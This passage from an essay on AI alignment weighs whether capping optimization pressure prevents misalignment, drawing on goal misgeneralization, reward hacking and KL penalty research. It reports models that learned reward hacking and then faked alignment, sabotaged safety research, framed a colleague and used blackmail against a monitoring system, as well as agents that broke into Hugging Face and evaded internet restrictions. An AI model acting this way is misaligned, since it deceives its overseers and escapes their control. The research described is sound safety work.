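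This is a fair description of the learned goal. If it also identifies the cause of the harm, pursuing the learned goal less strongly should reduce that harm. Whether it does depends on what broke the connection between the goal and the reward. In CoinRun, the researchers broke it by moving the coin. An agent with a weaker tendency to move right would still have had no particular tendency to go to the coin.

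Shah and colleagues built an environment in which the agent's own actions break the connection. The agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. At first it chops so poorly that any improvement increases its reward. It then becomes good enough to clear nearly all the trees, and its reward stays close to zero for a long time. With further training, it eventually learns to stop chopping when only a few trees remain.

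Goodhart's law fits this case well, and an agent that chopped less would have kept its forest. But capping training would have been a mistake, because a developer who stopped at the first peak in reward would have been left with an agent that was about to clear the forest. The agent needed to pursue its learned goal more mildly, which took more training.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a result that bears on whether reducing optimization pressure is the remedy. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in one corner. Suppose total reward in a maze runs from 0 to 1, and call a maze "revealing" if a mouse that perfectly pursues the corner can fall short of the best possible reward by more than C. Revealing mazes make up a fraction α of the training mazes and a larger fraction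 β of those the mouse meets afterwards. Training ends with some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best.

If α is no larger than ε, a corner-seeking mouse can pass, because it loses at most α on average in training. After training, it loses more than βC. For example, with α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, C = 0.8 and β = 0.9, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 afterwards.

A cap stops training further from the optimum, which makes ε larger and leaves more room for the wrong goal. Training harder would help in this example, because a mouse that loses more than 0.8 in every revealing maze cannot pass once ε is below 0.008. Raising the share of revealing mazes to 2.5% would also exclude that mouse, even at ε = 0.02. If training includes no revealing mazes, as when the CoinRun coin was always at the right, neither weaker nor stronger training can distinguish the two goals.

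Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to choose training situations by regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. An adversary looks for the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, and training then tries to reduce that regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes. The researchers proved that an agent within ε of the best possible result against this adversary is also within ε of the best average reward on any mix of the available mazes. In their experiments, practical versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the wrong goal.

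Other work also suggests that better data can help. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that more varied levels prevented the failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent generalized correctly after it continued to learn in levels with moved coins, even though it received no reward information there. The amount of variety an agent needs depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues tested a maze task in which the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

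Developers have to know which kinds of variety matter, and Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone can anticipate them all. Every training set has features that never change, such as the absence of a world war. Variety also doesn't help against a system that pursues an unwanted goal but knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. It would act exactly like a well-behaved system in every training situation. Shah and colleagues suggest examining the network's internal computation in such cases, though they note that a deceptive system might learn to evade those methods too.

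The regret method assumes that the reward is correct in the rare situations the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may be wrong there. Training harder on those situations could then teach the agent to exploit the error. Designers may therefore need both better data for the learned goal and a limit on how strongly the agent is optimized for the flawed reward, but the remedy for either problem can make the other worse.

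If a cap fails, the proxy-only view could still be true, because some proxies mislead at any pressure. But that explanation doesn't apply to CoinRun, where the reward was correct. The view holds only if its "flawed proxies" include goals that nobody chose and that a network learned from ambiguous data. A cap on the designers' own proxy was not designed to address those goals.

### When exploiting a flawed reward leads to wider misbehavior

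A flawed reward can also give a system bad goals. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models they had trained on coding tasks with exploitable scoring. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated. They then misbehaved much more widely, by pretending to be aligned, sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals.

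Jose and Stastny reproduced the wider misbehavior with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. For example, a program could exit before any test ran, or recognize the test inputs and return the expected answers.

The researchers then tested the models in unrelated situations. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading program if one more human portfolio manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can fabricate a violation. In another, it can use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. Models that had learned to cheat on the coding problems behaved worse across these tests, while those that never learned to cheat did not.

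Changing the instructions during training made a large difference. Some models received an extra passage telling them that their only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case. These models also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on the misbehavior tests as models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had likewise found this the most reliable remedy they tried.

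The proxy-only view explains how the misbehavior began, because a version of the coding environment without exploitable flaws did not produce it. The view explains less well why the misbehavior spread beyond cheating. Framing a colleague doesn't raise a model's score on a coding test, so selection for test scores doesn't directly favor it. The extra instruction also prevented the wider misbehavior without fixing the tests or stopping the cheating. Jose and Stastny suspect that the model had already learned from its earlier training to associate cheating with other bad conduct. On that account, cheating strengthens the whole pattern only when the model doesn't have permission to cheat.

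They also tried to change the association in advance. Before the coding tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it misbehaved even more than models that had not seen the documents, which is the opposite of what its stated views would have led a developer to expect. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents.

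Similar documents did work when they created a new association. The researchers wrote roughly 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. After the model trained on them learned to cheat, it reasoned this way much more often when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add an association but may not be able to override an existing one, though they tested only one model and one training environment.

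A cap that stopped training before the models learned to cheat might have prevented all of this, but a developer would have had to act almost as soon as the first exploits appeared. Training lasted only 24 steps, and in the runs with synthetic documents nearly every model was cheating after 10 to 15. Misbehavior rose as cheating became more common and then leveled off. By then almost every attempt at a problem succeeded by cheating, so the training method, which compares attempts with one another, had little left to reinforce.

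The evidence for changing the instructions is mixed. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that it had no measurable benefit in the models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model might then pass ordinary tests but still misbehave when a particular cue appears.

Outside these experiments, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. This is consistent with both excessive optimization of a proxy and a learned goal of scoring well, which can look the same from the outside.

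### Systems with frozen parameters

Developers often train a system with reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy it with frozen parameters, so the network no longer changes as it works. Freezing is the strictest cap on further training, but it does not undo what the network has already learned. The CoinRun agent, for example, was no longer learning when it ran past the coin.

The theorem on how much information a safe objective needs does not show that a frozen network is dangerous, because once deployed, the network does not explicitly optimize an objective over outcomes. Some researchers still worry that it may behave as if it did. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when a frozen system is safe to future work.

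## How much optimization useful work requires

A quantilizer that only copies human traders is perfectly safe but useless. Marklund and colleagues say the promise of superintelligence lies in doing things that people don't know how to do, and they acknowledge that keeping a system close to its base policy limits both its value and its danger. The objection to a cap is that any system that optimizes mildly enough to be safe will be too weak to do the work that justifies building it.

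### Which tasks fit under a cap

Let p be the probability that a plan drawn from the base distribution does the task, and c the probability that it causes a disaster. A single plan can do both, because the disaster may be a side effect that the proxy doesn't count. Suppose the ranking is accurate, in the sense that every plan that does the task ranks above every plan that doesn't. If q is larger than p, the quantilizer keeps all the successful plans along with some unsuccessful ones. If q is p or smaller, every plan it keeps succeeds. So

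chance of success = min(1, p/q)

and by Taylor's inequality

chance of disaster ≤ c/q

Now suppose the designers want a success rate of at least s and a chance of disaster of at most ε. The first demand requires q to be at most p/s, and the second requires q to be at least c/ε. Some value of q guarantees both only if

c/ε ≤ p/s

Whether a task meets this condition depends on how common successes are compared with disasters. For a 50% success rate and at most a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, successful plans must be at least 500,000 times as common in the base as disastrous ones. A very hard task can meet this condition if disasters are that much rarer than successes, but the system then has to draw and score an enormous number of plans.

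Two invented tasks have those same requirements. In the first, the trading agent looks for an unusually profitable trade. In the second, an AI looks for a drug for a disease with no known cure, and its base is the proposals that human researchers would make.

| | Profitable trade | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the base (p) | 1 in 50 | 1 in a trillion |
| Disaster in the base (c) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion |
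| Largest q that gives 50% success | 4% | 2 in a trillion |
| Smallest q that keeps disaster within the limit | 1% | 0.1% |
| Suitable values of q | 1% to 4% | none |

At q = 2%, the trading agent succeeds every time, and its chance of disaster is at most one in two million. No value of q makes the drug designer both effective and safe. At q = 0.1%, it would find a cure about once in a billion attempts. At q = two in a trillion, it would succeed half the time, but the bound on its chance of disaster would be 500, which is meaningless because no probability exceeds 1. To lower that bound to one in a million, its developers would have to show that disasters make up no more than two in a quintillion of the researchers' proposals, which nobody could measure.

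However, the bound is a worst case that assumes every disastrous plan ranks near the top. If disasters were spread evenly through the ranking, their frequency would stay at c for every q, and the drug designer could select harder without raising the risk. A system that fails the test might still be harmless, but its designers have no guarantee that it is. How close the actual risk comes to the bound depends on whether the plans that work are also the plans that do harm.

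### One demanding feat or many smaller jobs

Yudkowsky thinks the two go together for the task he cares about most. In a September 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, he said he expected that once a few developers could build AI capable of destroying the world, three months to two years would pass before too many others could as well. Somebody would have to remove the danger in that time. He argued that if people could do this without a superhuman AI, they could do it now, and he knew of no way to. As an example of the power needed, he described self-replicating nanosystems that melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI, though he said this was not the act he would choose. Milder systems interested him only if they could do the job, because he thought it was easy to make a system safe if it didn't have to.

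In the terms used above, Yudkowsky thinks p is close to zero for the feat that matters, because nothing people would ordinarily do achieves it. He also thinks achieving it requires a powerful mind to think about subjects in which dangerous strategies are easy to find. If so, disasters would be concentrated near the top of the ranking, where the worst-case bound is accurate.

Ngo was more optimistic, partly because he expected AI systems to do most of the alignment work from some point on. He proposed a breakthrough in alignment research as the feat. He thought AI systems would probably become far better than people at understanding the world before they became far better at seeking power, because training on research tasks gives them little practice in pursuing large goals over long periods. He also expected that early systems would create wealth and scientific advances, and that people would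 take the risk more seriously by then.

Yudkowsky replied that alignment research is one of the more dangerous things to ask an AI to do, since it involves writing AI code and modeling human psychology in great detail. He thought proving theorems would be much safer. He said he would turn to that approach at once if a machine-readable proof could save the world, but he could think of no feat that consisted only of proofs. Science is riskier because the system has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, and people then have to understand and judge the results. Ngo thought these were matters of degree, and that a system could have a little of the ability to plan effects in the world without having a lot.

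Part of Ngo's evidence was GPT-3, a language model that could do some reasoning but showed little sign of pursuing goals. That evidence is much weaker now, because developers have since trained models to work as agents, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face. A system that understands a lot but plans very little may still be possible, though developers would now have to build it deliberately.

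Neither of them framed the disagreement in terms of quantilizers, but the trade-off suggests a test. Suppose a research project consists of 1,000 pieces, the base does each piece well one time in ten, and reviewers can recognize good work. The project as a single plan has a base probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too low for any useful cap to permit. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that works piece by piece completes the whole project. The chance of a disaster anywhere in the project is then at most 10,000 times the base chance for one piece.

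If alignment research divides up like this, Ngo's proposal needs only mild selection. The calculation assumes that the harm from each piece doesn't depend on the others, and that reviewers never mistake bad work for good. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky thinks science is harder than proof partly because science requires human judgment, and Yudkowsky agreed. Yudkowsky's example of melting GPUs is harder to divide, because a half-finished nanosystem accomplishes nothing and many of its dangers come from how the parts work together.

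### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select them?

How much selection a task requires depends on how often the base already succeeds. For language models, some direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks each answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem, and training makes answers that pass more likely. Researchers can compare the model before and after training using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

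Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems with images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On a competition exam, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. During one training run, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

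Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce but does not teach it new ways to reason. In contrast, a distilled model, which learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, beat its base by a wide margin at every k.

*ProRL* (2025) argued the opposite, that reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve if it continues for long enough. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared twenty trained models, including a later version called ProRL v2, with their base models on physics and mathematics. Yang divided each improvement into three parts: finishing more answers within the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the base model had answered wrongly in all eight attempts. The last part was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four problem sets. At the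 length limit used in its training, ProRL v2 improved on physics only by finishing more answers within the limit.

The comparison used only eight attempts, and Yang's base models had already gained abilities through distillation, so it doesn't settle what prolonged training can do for a less developed model. But a result from a small model agrees with it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that the model got wrong before a short period of training and right afterwards. Before that training, the model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were correct.

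Other work found that training can add new abilities. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made a fair number of these solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve an even larger number of other problems. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. When they trained only on problems where all of the model's recent attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

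Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* why models learn little from such problems in ordinary training. The usual methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and there is nothing to reinforce. In their experiments with five models, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by half a percentage point on average. Cai and colleagues then gave the models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of their ability in each of three rounds, followed by more reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models' score, so the teacher's solutions supplied something that selecting among the models' own answers could not.

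The disagreement persists for very large models. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a model with a trillion parameters, describes the knowledge from earlier training as a "rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can achieve, but also reports that hard problems expanded the boundaries of the model's reasoning.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem 17% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use this example to argue that improving single steps can create a new capability. They trained models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five. The trained models reliably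 solved 22.6% of the tasks that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, with an average success rate of about 60% on those they solved.

A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would fail 128 times in a row 73% of the time, but it would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts 91% of the time. Whether training counts as adding an ability or selecting one the base model already had therefore depends partly on how many times the researchers sampled the base model.

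### What a cap would cost

Whether a cap prevents useful work depends on the density ratio the work requires. If the base solves a problem in one attempt out of four, a ratio of 4 is enough to solve it every time, and if the base needs 256 attempts on average, the required ratio is 256. A quantilizer with q = 1/256 and a reliable way to recognize correct answers would solve either problem every time. If Yue and colleagues are right about what training does, a cap of a few hundred would lose very little of training's benefit.

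Chen and colleagues' measurements also suggest that developers often apply more pressure than the work requires. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the single-attempt success rate on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have kept the higher pass@256 and lost almost nothing on single attempts. The extra training was wasteful even with a good program checking the answers, so the checker was not the main problem here.

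The type of cap also matters. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, the success rate with one attempt stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower. This was a single comparison, but a penalty meant to keep a model near its base evidently doesn't always preserve the base's range of solutions.

If training does add abilities, a cap blocks more useful work, because the base almost never produces that work and no moderate density ratio would make it common. Designers could first distill the ability into the base and then cap selection from there. But the new base may produce disasters at a different rate, which they would have to measure. The teacher may also have acquired its skill through heavy optimization, which the cap would not count.

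Long tasks can require a lot of optimization even if training adds nothing new. In Wang and colleagues' example, success at each step becomes 2.3 times as likely, which makes success over five steps 69 times as likely. If a system's success rate at each step of a 100-step project rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of finishing without a mistake rises from 0.003% to 37%, a factor of about 13,800. If designers capped the density ratio for the whole project at 100, the chance of success could not exceed 0.27%.

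They could instead cap each step at a ratio of only 1.1. As with the trading agent's successive choices, this is safe only if harm doesn't depend on how the steps combine. If it does, the guarantee allows harm at up to 13,800 times the base level. In a long calculation, a mistake in one line usually only makes the answer wrong, so a cap on each step is enough. Running a company for a year is riskier because the decisions build on one another.

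These estimates come mostly from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, working on problems with known answers. They suggest that a cap would reduce performance only slightly on exam questions, but they are weak evidence about research, where nobody knows how often the base would succeed.

### Tasks that a machine can check

So far the ranking has been accurate, but on hard tasks correct answers are rare and a poor check lets many wrong ones through. Let p be the base probability of a correct answer, and let w be the base probability of a wrong answer that passes the check. If the system chooses at random among answers that pass, the share of its choices that are wrong is

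w/(p + w)

and each passing answer becomes 1/(p + w) times as likely as in the base. With invented error rates and a problem that the base solves once in a million attempts:

| Check | Wrong answers that pass (w) | Density ratio | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hurried reviewer | 1 in 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |
| A set of software tests | 1 in a million | 500,000 | 50% |
| A proof checker | 1 in a billion | 999,000 | 0.1% |

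The proof checker applies about a hundred times as much pressure as the reviewer and gives far better results. A cap strict enough to protect against the reviewer's mistakes would prevent most of what the proof checker could do. A pass-or-fail check also limits selection without a cap, because no answer can score higher than a pass.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists areas where programs can check the work, including mathematics, software, formal logic and games. It notes that such checks remove the errors of a learned reward model, so the only remaining failure is an incorrect answer that passes. That failure can be serious, since the models that learned to cheat on Jose and Stastny's coding problems passed the checks this way and then misbehaved elsewhere.

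Even comparing an answer with the known one leaves some room for error. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a mathematics competition. One trained model had answered six of these problems correctly but had found a valid argument for only four. The gap was larger in Yang's study of 144 physics problems that only the trained model appeared to solve. After sampling the models again or reading their answers, Yang confirmed only 3.5% of these successes. Looking for problems that one model solves and another doesn't is a form of selection that favors lucky guesses and mistakes by the checker.

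*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable by a program whenever possible. It says open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, so developers still need learned reward models for it.

Research mathematics is the most demanding work for which nearly complete checks exist. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, while a proof in ordinary prose may contain errors that its readers miss. But no one can tell from a verified proof how much selection went into finding it. A result that took ten attempts from a model close to its base model would fit under a modest cap, but one that took a million attempts, or very heavy training beforehand, would not.

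For mathematics, that may matter less than it seems. If a system outputs only a formal proof, and only a proof checker reads it, the base chance of a disaster is extremely small. The condition c/ε ≤ p/s then lets designers use a very small q, and they are limited mainly by how many attempts they can generate. One reader of Yudkowsky and Ngo's conversation made a similar point about Pac-Man. A perfect player has effects in the world, but the best strategies in the game are harmless. Yudkowsky thought that a system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a vast memory for shallow patterns with a lot of search.

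A proof checker still can't verify that a theorem expresses what people meant. Experts in pure mathematics can usually check this by reading the statement, but much of the difficulty in alignment lies in getting the statement right. Researchers could ask an AI to prove that a system never takes a certain action in a formal model of the world, and the AI could produce a valid proof even if the model omits the action that matters.

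Ngo's proposal therefore looks strongest for the parts of alignment research where good checks exist. A program can verify a proof, and reviewers can rerun an experiment like Gao and colleagues', where the true objective is known by design. But nobody can test in advance whether the result will hold for a much more capable system, and convincing wrong answers to that question may be far more common than right ones. Selecting harder for reviewers' approval on that question would mostly produce better arguments for wrong conclusions.

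## Whether competing developers would accept a cap

The performance lost to a cap matters more when several companies are competing. If only one developer caps its system, it may lose customers to rivals whose uncapped systems score better, and those systems still pose the danger the cap was meant to remove.

### What one developer's cap achieves

Suppose ten equal firms run trading agents like the one in the earlier examples. Human traders would crash the market once in a million decisions, and each crash does a billion dollars of damage, which the firms share equally. An agent that keeps the top 20% of trades earns $19,000 per decision on average and causes $5,000 of expected damage, while one that keeps the top 1% earns $31,700 and causes $100,000.

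A firm that moves from the top 20% to the top 1% gains $12,700 and adds $95,000 of damage. It bears only a tenth of the damage, or $9,500, so it comes out $3,200 ahead whatever the other firms do. The table shows how much better or worse off a firm is, for each decision that every firm makes, than if all ten had kept their caps:

| | The firm keeps its cap | The firm loosens its cap |
|---|---|---|
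| The other nine keep theirs | 0 | +$3,200 |
| The other nine loosen theirs | −$85,500 | −$82,300 |

Each firm does better by loosening its cap, but all ten are much worse off if they all loosen theirs. A firm that keeps its cap while the other nine loosen theirs reduces the total damage by less than a tenth and has the worst result in the table.

Whether competing developers would accept a cap depends on how much of the damage each firm bears. A firm would keep its cap out of self-interest if it bore more than about 13% of the damage, as it would with seven equal firms. A law that made each firm pay for all the damage it caused would have the same effect.

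The objection also assumes that the uncapped system looks better than the capped one to whoever is choosing. A developer who noticed that optimization had made its system worse than the base, as it did in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, would restrain the system without outside pressure. Competition therefore threatens a cap mainly when the harm is rare, comes late or falls on other people.

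Even if this objection is right, the cap itself may work. If all ten firms kept their caps, the expected damage would stay at $5,000 per decision. The remaining problem is getting the firms to coordinate, and their failure to do so would not be evidence that anything besides flawed proxies and strong optimization makes alignment difficult.

### The alignment tax

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra development time, extra computing power or lost performance involved in making sure that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, but if alignment takes away all of the system's performance, developers can only choose between an unaligned system and no benefit at all.

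Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can accept it, or researchers can reduce it by advancing methods that are easier to align and making existing methods easier to align.

A cap's tax is mostly lost performance. A cap actually saves computation, because milder selection needs fewer samples. But the lost performance grows if rivals use better hardware to search more widely while the cap stays fixed. In the trading example, a rival might draw many trades from the human base and take the one with the highest expected profit. Leaving aside what a crash itself would earn:

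| Agent | Average profit per decision | Chance of a crash per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Capped at the top 20% | $19,000 | 0.0005% |
| Best of 100 | $30,100 | 0.01% |
| Best of 10,000 | $43,500 | 1% |
| Best of a million | $53,600 | 63% |

The capped firm earns 37% less than a rival that searches 100 trades and 65% less than one that searches a million. The rival that searches a million would wreck the market almost immediately, so few firms would copy it. Firms would be more tempted to copy the one that searches 100, because it would typically make thousands of very profitable decisions before its first crash.

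With a more reliable proxy, a method like Gillen's allows a looser cap, which lowers the tax. Developers would still be tempted to go slightly past whatever limit the method gave them, and then slightly further, because each small step would look harmless. In the ten-firm example, moving from the top 20% to the top 10% earns a firm another $3,500 and costs it only $500 in expected damage.

### Why some developers drop the KL penalty

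The KL penalty is the closest thing to a cap in the usual training of language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for it, which is to stop a model from exploiting the reward model's errors. Several developers have dropped the penalty in the newer kind of training where a program checks the answers.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes an open system for training models to reason at length. It removes the penalty for moving away from the original model. *DAPO* accepts that training on human feedback should keep a model close to where it started, but argues that a reasoning model can move far from that point during training, so "this restriction is not necessary." *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, gives a similar reason. The model diverges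 substantially with or without the penalty, and Mistral considers the computation needed to keep a copy of the original model "unjustified." *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long answers, follows *DAPO* in removing the penalty.

This would be a poor argument about safety, since a cap should prevent a model from moving far from the base. But these projects had less need of a cap. ByteDance and its partners scored answers with a simple rule, 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, because learned reward models are prone to exploitation. Mistral also worked on the quality of its checks, cutting its mathematics problems from about 700,000 to 38,000, in part by removing those where most of a model's attempts agreed on an answer different from the official one.

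These decisions therefore show that developers will drop a limit when they trust the proxy, but are weaker evidence of what developers would do if they knew dropping it was dangerous.

The benefit of dropping the penalty can be small. *AGPO* (2026) compared penalty weights of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Lowering the weight from 0.001 to zero raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points on each of five tests. With 256 attempts per problem, the gain was between zero and 0.9 points. The paper still calls zero the best setting in practice, although performance declined noticeably when training without the penalty ran for hundreds of steps. If developers give up a limit for about one point on a mathematics test, they may be unwilling to accept a cap that lowers performance by much more.

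ByteDance and its partners attribute DAPO's much larger gain, from 30 to 50 points on a competition exam, step by step to changes in the training method other than removing the penalty. The gain therefore doesn't measure how much performance developers lose by keeping the penalty.

Part of the apparent tax may also come from how developers implement the penalty. They have to estimate the KL divergence from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that performance depends on how they add the estimate to training. In one experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a penalty weight of 0.1, adding one type of estimate directly to the loss biased the training. The resulting model did worse than those trained with unbiased methods, both on problems like those in training and on other tasks. A developer who compared the biased version with no penalty would overestimate the tax. Using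 an unbiased method is a modest example of Christiano's second approach, reducing the tax.

### Why other developers keep it

Developers who keep the penalty often do so because training goes wrong without it. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a weight of only 0.0001 prevented this. *APO* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text, and found that a model without the penalty learned faster and led for most of training, but its reasoning then got worse. With the penalty, the model kept improving and did better on general tests.

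A developer has no competitive reason to drop a limit that improves its own product. But not every developer benefits, since Mistral reports that its model kept most of its original abilities without the penalty.

Such light penalties are also probably not caps in any useful sense. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. Under the exp(r/β) weighting described earlier, the best policy multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by e^(1/β). An exploit that fools the checker earns the same reward as a correct answer, so on a problem where the exploit is the only way to score, the trained model could use it half the time even if it was extremely rare in the base model.

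*Euston* (2026), which trained a model to judge whether mathematical statements are true or false, used a weight of 0.001. It describes this as low and says that it gives the model substantial freedom to move away from its base. The table shows how little different weights would restrict an exploit under these assumptions:

| Penalty weight | Used in | How rare the exploit can be in the base |
|---|---|---|
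| 0.1 | *A Comedy of Estimators* | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.001 | *Euston* | 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |
| 0.0001 | *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* | 1 in 10⁴³⁴³ |

Real training rarely reaches the best policy, so even a tiny weight can change the result. But the calculation helps explain why, in the experiments described earlier, models exploited a judge about equally at every weight from zero to 0.1. The visual-spatial researchers also saw exploitation, with their model sometimes leaving out the observations it was supposed to write down. When they began to reward length, the model padded some answers with extra formatting marks instead of more reasoning.

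Other penalties measure distance from a reference model that can change during training. *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, allows the reference model to be either the base or an earlier checkpoint from the same training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes distance from the model that produced the latest batch of answers. When rewards were sparse, removing this penalty made the error grow during training. But the penalty limited only how far the model moved between batches, and the models in those experiments had started from scratch, so they had no safe base to stay near.

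*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* studies a penalty on the model's distance from a reference model, which the developer resets at intervals to the current model. If each round reaches its best policy, the exp(r/β) factors multiply, where r is the reward and β is the penalty weight, so i rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty weight of β/i. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a penalty weight of 0.5, one round can multiply the odds of a rewarded answer by about 7, and five rounds by about 22,000. In summarization experiments, resetting the reference worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule. Developers therefore have a reason to choose a version that, over many rounds, hardly limits the model's total distance from its starting point.

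DAPO's training method also limits how much one round of training can raise the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). ByteDance and its partners raised this limit from about 20% to 28% so that the model would explore more. At 28% per round, a token with a probability of one in a million could become nearly certain after about 56 rounds, compared with 76 at the old limit. Limits of this kind slow training but don't cap the total change, so a developer can still go as far as it likes by running more rounds.

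### Pledges and pauses in 2026

The companies' public commitments are mixed too. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so its own policy now includes the objection from competition.

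Later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

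OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The new pause covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by the company's most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

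These decisions count against the strongest form of the objection, that no developer will accept a burden its rivals avoid. They are weaker evidence that a developer would accept a permanent cap. OpenAI's pauses followed failures by its own agents. Those failures exposed the company to blame and investigation, so it resembled a firm that bears a large share of the damage. The August pauses lasted only weeks. A cap on every future system would be a greater burden, and would often guard against harm that had not yet happened.

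Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed on its own only to the outside evaluators. The other two steps also need rivals or governments to act, which is what the objection would predict.

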